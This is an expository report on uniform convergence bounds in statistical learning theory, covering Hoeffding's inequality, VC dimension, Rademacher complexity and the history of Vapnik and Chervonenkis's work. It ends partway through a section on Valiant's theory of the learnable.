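# Uniform convergence bounds in learning theory: what they guarantee, and why they were built to study learnability and not to estimate error

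## What is the error of a learned rule, and why can training error mislead?

Statistical learning theory studies mathematically when a rule learned from examples will also work on new cases. One of its main tools is the uniform convergence bound, which guarantees that, with high probability, the error on the training data is close to the error on new data for every rule in some class at once. Working in the Soviet Union in the 1960s and early 1970s, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the first such bounds for learning. Textbooks now use them mostly to prove that a given class of rules can be learned. The bounds also give an error estimate for a single trained model, but it is usually far looser than an estimate from a test on fresh data. Why they work well for the first purpose and poorly for the second depends on which of several quantities "error" refers to.

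### The setting

In spam filtering, for example, each e-mail has a description $x$, such as the words in it, and a label $y$, which is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. A *rule*, also called a hypothesis or classifier, is a function $h$ that assigns a label to every possible e-mail. The learner must pick a rule using a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled e-mails.

The theory needs an assumption that connects old mail to new mail, and the usual one is that all examples, past and future, are independent draws from the same probability distribution $D$ over pairs $(x, y)$. The learner does not know $D$, and $D$ may be any distribution; a guarantee that holds for every $D$ is called *distribution-free*. von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, contrast this with standard statistics, where the analyst usually assumes that the distribution belongs to a known family and estimates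 its parameters. The labels can also be noisy. People who sort mail by hand make mistakes, and two e-mails with the same description can have different labels, so even the best possible filter may have an error well above zero.

Independence is a strong assumption. It is reasonable for handwritten digits from many writers, but it fails in drug discovery, an example from von Luxburg and Schölkopf, because chemists carefully choose the few compounds they test. Spam is a doubtful case because a spammer who rewrites messages to get past the filter changes the distribution, and then none of the guarantees below apply.

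A *loss* measures how bad a single prediction is. For a spam filter the simplest choice is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The *true error* of a rule is its average loss on fresh draws from $D$, and its *training error* is its average loss on the sample:

$$L_D(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x) \neq y], \qquad L_S(h) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : h(x_i) \neq y_i\}.$$

Many authors call $L_D(h)$ the "risk" and $L_S(h)$ the "empirical risk". The learner can compute $L_S(h)$ by counting, but computing $L_D(h)$ requires knowing $D$.

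The learner first chooses a *hypothesis class* $H$, the set of rules under consideration. For the filter, $H$ might contain every rule of the form "flag the message if it contains at least one word from this blacklist", where the blacklist can be any subset of a 1,000-word dictionary. That makes $2^{1000}$ rules. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) chooses a rule $\hat h$ in $H$ with the lowest training error. If several rules tie, ERM may choose any of them.

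### Three quantities and one overloaded name

Once the learner has chosen $\hat h$, three numbers are of interest. The true error $L_D(\hat h)$ is what the user of the filter will experience. The *generalisation gap* is $L_D(\hat h) - L_S(\hat h)$, the amount by which the training error understates the true error. The *excess error* is $L_D(\hat h) - \min_{h \in H} L_D(h)$, the price of having picked $\hat h$ instead of the best rule in the class. So the same true error splits in two ways:

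$$L_D(\hat h) = \text{training error} + \text{gap} = \text{lowest true error in } H + \text{excess error}.$$

If the chosen filter mislabels 2% of the training mail and 7% of new mail, and the best blacklist in the class would mislabel 5% of new mail, then the gap is 0.05 and the excess error is 0.02.

Either the gap or the excess error can be large while the other is close to zero. Suppose 40% of mail is spam and a filter lets every message through. Its true error is 0.40 and its training error will be near 0.40, so the gap is almost zero. The filter is still useless, and its excess error is large if a much better rule was available. Now suppose the labels are fair coin flips with no relation to the messages. Every rule then has a true error of one half, so the excess error is always zero. A rule that has memorised the sample has a training error of zero, which makes its gap one half.

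Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an intermediate case. Every example has label 1 with probability 0.9, whatever its description, and the learner uses the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training example. The rule is wrong when the copied label differs from the new example's label, which happens with probability $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$ however much training data there is. Always answering 1 would reduce the error to 0.10.

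| Case | Training error | True error | Gap | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let everything through; the best rule in the class has error 0.05 | about 0.40 | 0.40 | about 0 | 0.35 |
| Nearest neighbour, labels 1 with probability 0.9; best rule has error 0.10 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Memorised sample, coin-flip labels | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

"Generalisation error" has no settled meaning in the literature, which makes these quantities needlessly hard to keep apart. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, use it as a synonym for true error, as does the *Generalization* section of *Dive into Deep Learning*, an online textbook. Others use it for the gap. Hsu (2020), in the conference slides *Discussion on generalization and margins*, lists both definitions as current and adds that people care about the true error, while uniform convergence is a good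 tool for the gap. By von Luxburg and Schölkopf's definition, a classifier "generalizes well" when its gap is small, so the filter that lets everything through generalises very well. Their survey and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's book both call excess error "estimation error". From here on, this report uses the terms true error, generalisation gap and excess error, each with the one meaning given above.

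### One rule, fixed in advance

Suppose a colleague hands over a finished filter $h$, written before anyone collected the sample. Its error on the sample is then an honest measurement. Each e-mail is an independent trial in which the filter fails with probability $L_D(h)$, so the number of failures has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin, and $L_S(h)$ equals $L_D(h)$ on average. How far apart the two can be on a single sample is the subject of Hoeffding's inequality. Chernoff (1952) and Okamoto (1958) proved it for binomial variables, and Hoeffding (1963) gave the general form. For a loss between 0 and 1, and any $\epsilon > 0$,

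$$\Pr\big[\,|L_S(h) - L_D(h)| \geq \epsilon\,\big] \leq 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

The proof is short, and Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (1996), give it in full. Let $k$ be the number of errors on the sample, with mean $nL_D(h)$. For any $s > 0$, Markov's inequality for the positive variable $e^{s(k - nL_D(h))}$ gives

$$\Pr[k - nL_D(h) \geq n\epsilon] \leq e^{-sn\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(k - nL_D(h))}\big].$$

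Because the examples are independent, the expectation on the right is a product of $n$ factors, one per example. Each factor is at most $e^{s^2/8}$, since each loss lies between 0 and 1. The right side is therefore at most $e^{-sn\epsilon + ns^2/8}$, which is smallest at $s = 4\epsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. The same argument bounds deviations in the other direction, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

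To turn this into a margin of error, set the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solve for $\epsilon$:

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the margin $\epsilon$ is about 0.043. If the colleague's filter mislabels 6% of the sample, its true error is very probably below 10.3%. Raising the confidence to 99.9% widens the margin only to 0.062. But halving the margin takes four times as much data, and a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence takes over 18,000 examples.

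The formula does not depend on $D$, on how the filter works or on how many words are in its dictionary. This generality makes the bound somewhat loose, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable case, a true error of one half. Bernstein's inequality, which Devroye and his co-authors also state, uses the variance of the loss. For a filter whose true error is 0.02, it reduces the margin at 1,000 examples to roughly 0.013.

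### A rule that memorises its sample

All of this holds for a rule fixed before the sample is drawn, but the learner uses the sample to find its rule.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David open their book with a filter that memorises. It stores every past message that the user marked as spam, flags a new message if it matches one in the store, and lets everything else through. As a formula,

$$h_S(x) = \begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } x = x_i \text{ for some } i \text{ in the sample,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

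Unless identical messages have conflicting labels, $h_S$ has zero training error on every sample, so ERM may well select it. Suppose that half of all mail is spam and that no message recurs word for word. The filter then lets through every new message, so its true error is one half. If Hoeffding's inequality applied, the chance of a gap above 0.043 between training and true error would be at most 5% with 1,000 examples. The actual gap is always 0.5, even with a million examples.

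The proof above fails at the independence step. When $h$ depends on the whole sample, so does its loss on any one example, and the $n$ losses are no longer independent trials with mean $L_D(h)$. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each memorising rule if the rule is fixed before the sample is drawn. For example, a filter that memorised last year's spam will get about half of this year's messages wrong, which matches its true error. Searching through rules causes the problem because each rule can have a misleadingly low error on a small fraction of samples, and those samples differ from rule to rule. A learner that searches through enough rules will find one with a misleadingly low error on the sample it was given.

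Training error can mislead even when no rule memorises the examples. Suppose a rule guesses labels at random, so that its true error is one half. The chance that it gets ten out of ten examples right is 1 in 1,024. Among 1,000 such rules guessing independently, the chance that at least one gets all ten right is about 62%.

A rule with the lowest training error can have an excess error of 1, the largest possible value, even when every rule in the class obeys Hoeffding's inequality. Devroye and his co-authors set finding such a class as an exercise, and memorising rules provide one. Suppose an address receives only spam, again with no exact repeats, and the class contains every filter that flags only the messages in a finite store, plus one filter that flags everything. The filter that flags everything is never wrong. The filter that has stored the sample is wrong on every new message, but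 it also has zero training error, so ERM can select either filter.

Ordinary-looking classes contain $h_S$, even though nobody would write such a filter on purpose. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that polynomials can represent the same behaviour. If $x$ is a single number, take the polynomial $p(x) = -\prod (x - x_i)^2$, with the product running over the training examples labelled 1, and answer 1 wherever $p(x) \geq 0$. The polynomial is zero at those examples and negative everywhere else. A learner who allows polynomials of any degree therefore also allows the memorising rule.

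For ERM the direction of the mistake is predictable, at least on average. Let $h^*$ be the best rule in the class. It does not depend on the sample, so its expected training error equals its true error. The training error of $\hat h$ is never higher than that of $h^*$, because ERM picks the lowest. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[L_S(\hat h)] \;\leq\; L_D(h^*) \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}[L_D(\hat h)].$$

On average, then, the training error of the chosen rule is too low even as an estimate of the best that the class can do. Subtracting also shows that the expected gap is at least as large as the expected excess error. (The filter that lets everything through escapes this, with its tiny gap and large excess error, because ERM would not have chosen it.)

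### Two ways out

One solution is a *held-out estimate*, the average loss of the finished rule on examples that the learner set aside before training. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls splitting the data this way the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Because the rule was chosen without the held-out examples, Hoeffding's inequality applies again, and 1,000 of them give the margin of 0.043 however the learner found the rule.

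Setting examples aside leaves fewer for training, which is a problem when data are scarce. In *cross-validation* the learner divides the data into $k$ parts, trains on all but one part, tests on the part left out, repeats this for each part in turn, and averages the $k$ errors. This uses every example for both training and testing, but the average combines the errors of $k$ different rules and is harder to relate to the true error of any one of them.

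The other solution is to train on all the data but restrict the class of rules beforehand, so that the search cannot return a rule like $h_S$. We don't know in advance which rule the search will return, so the bound has to hold for every rule in the class at once.

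## What does a uniform convergence bound say, and how is it proved?

A uniform convergence bound for a class $H$ has the following form. For every distribution $D$ and every sample size $n$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample $S$, every rule $h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$|L_S(h) - L_D(h)| \leq \epsilon(n, \delta).$$

The margin $\epsilon(n,\delta)$ depends on the class but not on $D$ or $h$, and it shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

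A great deal hangs on where the words "every rule" stand. Compare these two statements:

$$\text{for every } h \in H: \quad \Pr_S\big[\,|L_S(h) - L_D(h)| \leq \epsilon\,\big] \geq 1-\delta,$$

$$\Pr_S\big[\,\text{for every } h \in H: \; |L_S(h) - L_D(h)| \leq \epsilon\,\big] \geq 1-\delta.$$

Hoeffding's inequality gives the upper line for any class, with a different set of unlucky samples for each rule. The lower line requires a single set of unlucky samples, with total probability at most $\delta$, outside which no rule in the class has a gap larger than $\epsilon$. The memorising filters satisfy the upper line but not the lower one. For every sample, the class contains the filter that has stored that sample's spam, and this filter has a gap of 0.5, so the probability in the lower line is zero for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5.

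A shorter way to write the lower line uses the largest deviation over the class,

$$\Delta_S = \sup_{h \in H} |L_S(h) - L_D(h)|,$$

where "sup" means the maximum, or the limiting value if no rule attains it. The bound then reads $\Pr[\Delta_S > \epsilon] \leq \delta$, and *uniform convergence* means that $\Delta_S$ tends to zero in probability as the sample grows.

### A finite class

Suppose $H$ contains $N$ rules. The largest deviation reaches $\epsilon$ if the first rule is off by $\epsilon$, or the second is, and so on down the list. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the *union bound*. Hoeffding's inequality takes care of each term in the sum:

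$$\Pr[\Delta_S \geq \epsilon] \;\leq\; \sum_{h \in H} \Pr\big[\,|L_S(h) - L_D(h)| \geq \epsilon\,\big] \;\leq\; 2N e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving gives

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 examples, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.043 for a single rule and about 0.073 for 1,000 rules. For a million rules it is still only 0.094, because the margin depends on the logarithm of $N$. But natural classes can be far larger. A 1,000-word dictionary allows $2^{1000}$ blacklists, so $\ln N$ is about 693 and the margin with 1,000 e-mails is 0.59, which is too wide to be useful. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 139,000 e-mails.

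The union bound is also loose whenever two rules can fail on the same sample. Two blacklists that differ in one rare word make the same mistakes on nearly every sample, so they fail together, but the sum counts both failures in full. For an infinite class, the sum is infinite and the argument gives no useful bound.

### Counting labellings instead of rules

Suppose a mail server gives each message a score $x$ for the sender's reputation, and the class consists of the rules "flag the message if $x \leq a$", one for each real number $a$. The class is infinite, but on five messages with different scores its rules can produce only six labellings: flag none, flag the lowest, flag the lowest two, and so on up to all five. On $r$ messages with different scores, they produce $r+1$ of the $2^r$ possible labellings.

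Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, turned this kind of count into a general method. Their *growth function* $m(r)$ is the largest number of different labellings that the class can produce on any $r$ points. They worked with events and their frequencies. In learning, the event for each rule is that the rule gets an example wrong. The probability of this event is the true error, and its frequency in the sample is the training error. Once the correct labels are given, each labelling corresponds to exactly one pattern of mistakes, so the two counts are equal.

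We can't simply replace $N$ with $m(n)$ in the finite bound. Two thresholds that give the same labels to all $n$ training messages have the same training error, but their true errors can differ because true error also depends on messages outside the sample. The proof therefore has to eliminate the true error $L_D(h)$ before it can count labelings.

### The ghost sample

To do so, Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced a second sample $S'$ of $n$ examples, independent of $S$. Nobody has to collect it. It exists only in the argument, which is why later authors call it a *ghost sample*. If $n \geq 2/\epsilon^2$, then

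$$\Pr[\Delta_S > \epsilon] \;\leq\; 2\,\Pr\Big[\sup_{h \in H} |L_S(h) - L_{S'}(h)| \geq \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big].$$

To see why, suppose that $S$ is a bad sample, so that some rule $h_0$ has a training error more than $\epsilon$ away from its true error. The choice of $h_0$ may depend on $S$ in any way, but it does not depend on $S'$, so on the ghost sample $h_0$ behaves like a rule fixed in advance. The variance of $L_{S'}(h_0)$ is at most $1/(4n)$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that $L_{S'}(h_0)$ is more than $\epsilon/2$ away from $L_D(h_0)$ is at most $1/(n\epsilon^2)$, which is no more than one half. Otherwise, $L_{S'}(h_0)$ lies within $\epsilon/2$ of the true error while $L_S(h_0)$ lies more than $\epsilon$ from it, so the two are at least $\epsilon/2$ apart. The event on the right therefore has at least half the probability of a bad sample, and it involves only the behaviour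 of the rules on $2n$ points.

### Shuffling the two samples

All $2n$ examples are drawn independently from the same distribution $D$, so shuffling them does not change any probabilities. We can therefore draw a pool of $2n$ examples first and then split it at random into two equal halves, $S$ and $S'$. Once the pool is fixed, the only randomness left is in the split, which does not depend on $D$.

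A single rule that is wrong on $M$ examples in the pool, $K$ of them in $S$, has error rate $K/n$ on $S$ and $(M-K)/n$ on the rest of the pool. These rates differ by at least $\epsilon/2$ exactly when $K/n$ is at least $\epsilon/4$ away from its average, $M/(2n)$. Vapnik and Chervonenkis wrote the exact probability of such a gap as a sum of ratios of binomial coefficients. They stated that it is at most $2e^{-\epsilon^2 n/8}$, but omitted the proof as "a simple but long computation". A shorter proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which also holds for draws without replacement and gives $2e^{-2n(\epsilon/4)^2}$, the same bound.

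Suppose a filter misclassifies 200 e-mails in a pool of 2,000. A random split of the pool into equal halves puts about 100 mistakes in each. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the bad event is a split at least as uneven as 150 to 50, and its probability is at most 1.3%.

What remains is to cover all the rules at once. On the fixed pool, the class produces at most $m(2n)$ different labellings, and two rules with the same labelling have the same $K$ in every deal. So keep one representative rule for each labelling. Choosing the representatives takes only the pool and not the deal, so they are all fixed before the shuffle, and the union bound applies to them with $m(2n)$ in place of $N$. Together with the factor of 2 from the ghost sample, this gives Theorem 2 of the 1971 paper:

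$$\Pr[\Delta_S > \epsilon] \;\leq\; 4\,m(2n)\,e^{-\epsilon^2 n/8}.$$

The condition $n \geq 2/\epsilon^2$ costs nothing, because for smaller samples the right-hand side is above 1 and the inequality is trivially true.

For half-lines, $m(2n) = 2n+1$, and the margin at 95% confidence is 0.31 with 1,000 examples, 0.11 with 10,000 and 0.036 with 100,000. Much of this margin comes from the method of proof. The exponent is $\epsilon^2 n/8$, compared with $2\epsilon^2 n$ for a finite class. Replacing $\epsilon$ with $\epsilon/2$ in the ghost-sample step shrinks the exponent by a factor of four, and comparing each half with the pool in the shuffle shrinks it by another factor of four. In 1982 Devroye recovered the full exponent by using a much larger ghost sample, of $n^2 - n$ examples, which requires evaluating the growth function at $n^2$ instead of $2n$. For half-lines and 1,000 examples, his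 version reduces the margin from 0.31 to about 0.10.

### Growth is exponential or polynomial

The theorem is informative only if $m$ grows slowly enough. The memorising filters can label any number of distinct messages in every possible way, so $m(2n) = 4^n$. This grows faster than $e^{-\epsilon^2 n/8}$ shrinks for every $\epsilon$ up to 1, so the bound gets worse as data accumulate. If $m(2n)$ is at most some fixed power of $n$, the exponential eventually shrinks faster than $m(2n)$ grows, and the bound tends to zero.

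Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that $m(r)$ either equals $2^r$ for every $r$ or is bounded by a polynomial. In the second case, $m(r) \leq r^k + 1$ for every $r \geq 1$, where $k$ is the smallest number of points for which the class cannot produce every labelling, so that $m(k) < 2^k$. Intermediate growth rates such as $m(r) = 2^{\sqrt{r}}$ are therefore impossible.

Today this is usually expressed through the *VC dimension* $d$. A class *shatters* a set of points if it can produce every labelling of them, and $d$ is the size of the largest set it shatters, so $d = k-1$. Half-lines have VC dimension 1. They shatter any single message, because the threshold can lie on either side of its score, but they cannot shatter two. If the scores are 2 and 5, no threshold flags the 5 and passes the 2. To show that $d$ is at least some number, it is enough to find one shattered set of that size. Half-planes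 have VC dimension 3, and they shatter the corners of a triangle even though they cannot shatter three points on a line.

The sharp form of the result is the *Sauer–Shelah lemma*. For a class of VC dimension $d$,

$$m(r) \;\leq\; \sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{r}{i},$$

and for $r \geq d \geq 1$ this sum is at most $(er/d)^d$. The proof is by induction, removing one point at a time. Write $B(d, r)$ for the sum. If $d = 0$, no point can receive both labels, so there is only one labelling, and $B(0, r) = 1$. Otherwise, take the labellings that the class produces on $r$ points and delete the last point. Some of the shorter labellings come from a single longer one, and others come from two, one for each label of the deleted point. Let there be $a$ of the former and $b$ of the latter. The class then produces $a + b$ labellings on $r-1$ points and $a + 2b$ on $r$ points.

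By induction, $a + b$ is at most $B(d, r-1)$. Now look at the $b$ labellings that extend both ways. If they shattered some set of $d$ points, adding the deleted point would give a shattered set of $d+1$ points, which is impossible. So their VC dimension is at most $d - 1$, and $b$ is at most $B(d-1, r-1)$. Hence

$$a + 2b \;\leq\; B(d, r-1) + B(d-1, r-1) = B(d, r),$$

where the last step is the rule that builds Pascal's triangle.

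| Class | Labellings of 10 points, out of 1,024 | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Half-lines, $x \leq a$ | 11 | 1 |
| Intervals, $a \leq x \leq b$ | 56 | 2 |
| Half-planes | 92 | 3 |
| Blacklists over 1,000 words | 1,024 | 1,000 |
| Convex polygons in the plane | 1,024 | infinite |
| Memorising filters | 1,024 | infinite |

The blacklists shatter a set of 1,000 messages that each contain a different dictionary word, since any subset of the words is an allowed blacklist. They cannot shatter 1,001 messages, because that would take $2^{1001}$ rules and there are only $2^{1000}$ blacklists. Convex polygons shatter any number of points on a circle, because the polygon with a subset of the points as its corners contains none of the others. The number of adjustable parameters is a poor guide to VC dimension. The rules that answer 1 where $\sin(tx)$ is positive have only one parameter, $t$, but their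 VC dimension is infinite.

Putting the lemma into Theorem 2 gives a margin that depends on the class only through $d$:

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{8}{n}\Big(d \ln\frac{2en}{d} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\Big)}.$$

Apart from the logarithm, the bound depends on the ratio of $d$ to $n$, so a class with twice the VC dimension needs about twice the data. The constants are large, though. A linear filter with one weight per dictionary word and a threshold has VC dimension 1,001, and by this formula it needs about 39 million e-mails to reach a margin of 0.05.

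Vapnik and Chervonenkis announced the lemma without proof in 1968, in a paper with a three-page limit, according to Bottou's *In hindsight* (2013). Their 1971 proof uses the induction above but ends with a slightly larger sum, which runs to $d+1$. Norbert Sauer published the optimal bound in 1972, after Paul Erdős had asked him whether such a result was true. Saharon Shelah, working in mathematical logic, reached it the same year. A web note on Bottou's site, *On the Vapnik-Chevonenkis-Sauer lemma*, suggests that Erdős may have heard of the question through the 1968 announcement, though Sauer did not remember where the question had come from.

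### Rademacher complexity

The growth function is defined by the worst possible set of $r$ points, which the actual distribution may never produce. Suppose an address only ever receives 100 different messages, with fixed labels. The memorising filters still have infinite VC dimension, but they can produce at most $2^{100}$ labellings of this address's mail, however large the sample, so uniform convergence holds. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that uniform convergence holds for a given distribution $D$ if and only if the expected logarithm of the number of labellings on the sample, divided by $n$, tends to zero, but checking this condition requires knowing $D$.

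*Rademacher complexity* replaces the count with something that the learner can measure. Record the two labels as $+1$ and $-1$, and let $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n$ be fair coin flips with the same two values. Then

$$\mathcal{R}(H) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{h \in H} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i h(x_i)\Big].$$

The sum is large when the rule's answers agree with the coin flips. von Luxburg and Schölkopf accordingly read the quantity as the ability of the class to fit random labels. If the best rule in the class makes a fraction $e$ of mistakes on the random labels, the supremum is $1 - 2e$. The complexity is therefore 0 for a single rule and 1 for a class that shatters every sample. To estimate it, a learner can keep the messages, replace their labels with coin flips, run ERM and note the training error. (For many classes, finding the exact minimum is a hard computation.)

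The coin flips come from a variant of the 1971 proof. Instead of shuffling the whole pool, one tosses a coin for each $i$ and swaps the $i$-th real example with the $i$-th ghost example if it lands heads. The resulting bound, in the form that von Luxburg and Schölkopf give, holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every rule in the class:

$$L_D(h) \;\leq\; L_S(h) + 2\mathcal{R}(H) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

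When the loss only records whether a prediction is right or wrong, the bound holds with $\mathcal{R}(H)$ in place of $2\mathcal{R}(H)$. The bound can also use the complexity measured on the actual sample instead of its average over samples, but the last term is then somewhat larger.

For half-lines, if we order the messages by score and add up their coin flips from the left, the best threshold is where the running total peaks. This total is a random walk, and a classical result about such walks gives $\mathcal{R}(H)$ of about 0.05 for 1,000 examples. The best threshold therefore gets about 52.5% of the random labels right. At 95% confidence, the true error of every threshold is at most about 0.09 above its training error, compared with 0.31 from the 1971 theorem.

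### From the largest deviation to the chosen rule

All of these results bound $\Delta_S$, but a learner cares about the one rule $\hat h$ that it ends up with. A short lemma makes the connection. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi credit it to a 1974 book by Vapnik and Chervonenkis. If ERM chooses $\hat h$ from $H$, then

$$|L_S(\hat h) - L_D(\hat h)| \leq \Delta_S \qquad \text{and} \qquad L_D(\hat h) - \inf_{h \in H} L_D(h) \leq 2\Delta_S.$$

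The left inequality holds because $\hat h$ is a member of $H$, and $\Delta_S$ is the largest deviation of any member. For the right one, let $h^*$ be the best rule in the class. (If no rule is best, take one as close to the lowest true error as desired.) Then

$$L_D(\hat h) \;\leq\; L_S(\hat h) + \Delta_S \;\leq\; L_S(h^*) + \Delta_S \;\leq\; L_D(h^*) + 2\Delta_S.$$

The outer steps each switch between a rule's training error and its true error, which differ by at most $\Delta_S$. Only the middle step uses ERM, under which no rule in $H$ has a lower training error than $\hat h$. The bound on the gap therefore holds for any method of choosing a rule from $H$, while the bound on excess error needs a rule that at least approximately minimises training error. If a rule's training error is within $\eta$ of the minimum, its excess error is at most $2\Delta_S + \eta$.

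For 1,000 rules and 1,000 examples, $\Delta_S$ is at most 0.073 with 95% confidence. The training error of the chosen rule is then within 0.073 of its true error, and its excess error is at most 0.146. The bound on excess error can be improved because the last step of the chain involves only $h^*$, which does not depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single rule is enough there. Splitting the 5% failure probability equally between the two outer steps gives a bound of $0.073 + 0.043 = 0.116$.

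Devroye and his co-authors point out that a single bound on $\Delta_S$ both shows that ERM does nearly as well as the best rule in the class and lets us estimate the true error from the training error, without a test sample. They add that whenever the bound guarantees that the chosen rule is close to the best in the class, it must also provide a good estimate of that rule's error, and vice versa.

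This equivalence holds for the bound, but the quantities themselves can differ. With the coin-flip labels, for example, $\Delta_S$ is at least one half for the memorising filters, although no rule has any excess error. $\Delta_S$ also depends on the worst rule in the class, which ERM may never choose.

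## What question were the bounds built to answer, and how do they answer it?

Vapnik and Chervonenkis wanted to know why a machine that makes no mistakes on its training examples should make few on new ones. It took them about four years to get from that question to uniform convergence.

### Moscow, 1962 to 1966

In the early 1960s Vapnik and Chervonenkis were doctoral students at the Institute of Automation and Remote Control in Moscow, where learning machines were a popular subject, as Bottou notes. *Chervonenkis's Recollections* (Chervonenkis, 2015), a memoir he wrote for colleagues in 2004, starts with a puzzle from the autumn of 1962. A teacher labels examples with one of $N$ known rules, and the machine crosses out every rule that disagrees with the teacher's labels. The students hoped that a well-chosen sequence of about $\log N$ examples would leave only the teacher's rule, much as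 one counterfeit coin among $N$ can be found in about $\log N$ weighings.

A simple counterexample shows that this isn't always possible. Suppose there are $N-1$ messages and $N$ rules, where each of the first $N-1$ rules flags a different single message and the last rule flags nothing. If the teacher uses the last rule, each example eliminates only one other rule, so the machine has to see all $N-1$ messages to identify the teacher's rule.

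In March 1963 they changed the problem in two ways. The examples now came independently from an unknown distribution, and the machine could end up with any rule whose true error was below some small $\epsilon$. This takes the sting out of the counterexample, because a surviving wrong rule errs only on a message that has not turned up yet, and such a message is probably rare. A rule with true error above $\epsilon$ gets all $n$ examples right with probability less than $(1-\epsilon)^n$, so by the union bound

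$$\Pr[\text{some rule with true error above } \epsilon \text{ survives}] \;\leq\; N(1-\epsilon)^n \;\leq\; Ne^{-\epsilon n}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ shows that $n = (\ln N + \ln(1/\delta))/\epsilon$ examples are enough. For the $2^{1000}$ blacklists, with $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, that is about 13,900 e-mails.

Vovk, Papadopoulos and Gammerman (2015) report in *Measures of Complexity* that other researchers criticised this result as a very special case because it required a finite list of rules and no training errors. A rival group at the institute, led by Mark Aizerman, had a guarantee for linear rules that did not require a finite list. It needed a sample of order $D^2/\rho^2$, where $D$ is the diameter of the set of points and $\rho$ is the distance between the two classes, so the required sample became impractically large when the classes nearly touched.

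ERM was already known. In 1962 W. H. Highleyman had treated learning as minimising training error, on the grounds that each rule's training error converges to its true error. The mathematician Yakov Khurgin and his student Loginov calculated that about 300 observations would bring the learner within 10% of the lowest true error, and about 10,000 within 1%, whatever the class of rules. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had to review their paper, which led to a heated argument in the summer of 1965. Khurgin argued that because the estimate held for any fixed rule, it held for all of them. But an estimate that is very likely to hold for each rule taken alone may be unlikely to hold for all of them at once, as the memorising filters show. Chervonenkis answered that a person met at random in Moscow is very unlikely to have syphilis, but the odds are different in a venereal clinic, and searching for the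 best rule is like going to the clinic. When Khurgin objected, "You are demanding uniform convergence," Chervonenkis agreed that they were. By his account, this was the first time anyone mentioned the idea.

They still could not prove that ERM works for linear rules on continuous data. At a conference aboard a ship on the Black Sea that September, one speaker after another presented algorithms that converged without restrictions, and the two had no alternative to offer.

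In June 1966, Vapnik and Chervonenkis found a way forward in the *generalised portrait*, their method for separating two classes with a hyperplane. The hyperplane depends on only a few of the training examples, now known as support vectors, and in $p$ dimensions there are at most $p$ of them. Take $n+1$ examples and set one aside at random. If it is not a support vector, removing it does not change the hyperplane, so a machine trained on the other $n$ examples classifies it correctly. The probability that it is a support vector is at most $p/(n+1)$, so the expected true error after training on $n$ examples is also at most $p/(n+1)$. With 1,000 dimensions and 19,999 examples, the bound is 5%. Vapnik thought the result too simple to publish, and it first appeared in their 1974 book.

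Setting aside one example provides a single test. Chervonenkis then imagined testing on a second sample as large as the training sample, which became the ghost sample of the 1971 proof. There were only finitely many ways to label the two samples together, so the 1963 argument applied again. By his account, the growth function dates from the same day.

In July 1966, Vapnik and Chervonenkis wrote a paper about machines that make no training errors. Chervonenkis then remembered Khurgin's objection and saw that the same argument could prove uniform convergence, which also covers rules that do make training errors. They worried that critics would dismiss the growth function by saying that uniform convergence might hold far more widely, so that same month they also drafted necessary conditions for uniform convergence.

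Vapnik and Chervonenkis announced the results in *The uniform convergence of frequencies of the appearance of events to their probabilities* (1968). Its introduction, which Bottou quotes, describes a uniform law of large numbers as "necessary in the construction of learning algorithms". They published the proofs in a probability journal in 1971. In that paper's introduction, they leave out this motive and mention only "many applications" in which someone must judge the probabilities of a whole class of events from one sample. Their worked example is Glivenko's theorem from classical statistics, which states that the fraction of a sample at or below $a$ converges to the true probability uniformly over all $a$. The theorem follows from their result for half-lines.

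Chervonenkis recalls that he and Vapnik came across Glivenko's theorem only while preparing the final version of the 1968 announcement, although someone who read only the 1971 paper could easily take the theory for a generalisation of that theorem. He wrote his memoir almost forty years after the events, so the exact months and the dialogue deserve some caution, but the sentence from 1968 supports his account of the motive.

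### Valiant's theory of the learnable

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant modeled *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) on computability theory. Computability theory had established what machines can and cannot compute, and Valiant wanted to establish what they can learn in a feasible number of steps.

In Valiant's setting, the learner receives positive examples of a concept, drawn at random from an arbitrary distribution, and in some cases may also ask an oracle whether a given item is an example. He calls a class of programs learnable if an algorithm can find, with probability at least $1-1/h$, a program in the class that never accepts a non-example and misses at most a fraction $1/h$ of the positive examples. The algorithm must run in time polynomial in $h$, the number of variables and the size of the program to be learned.

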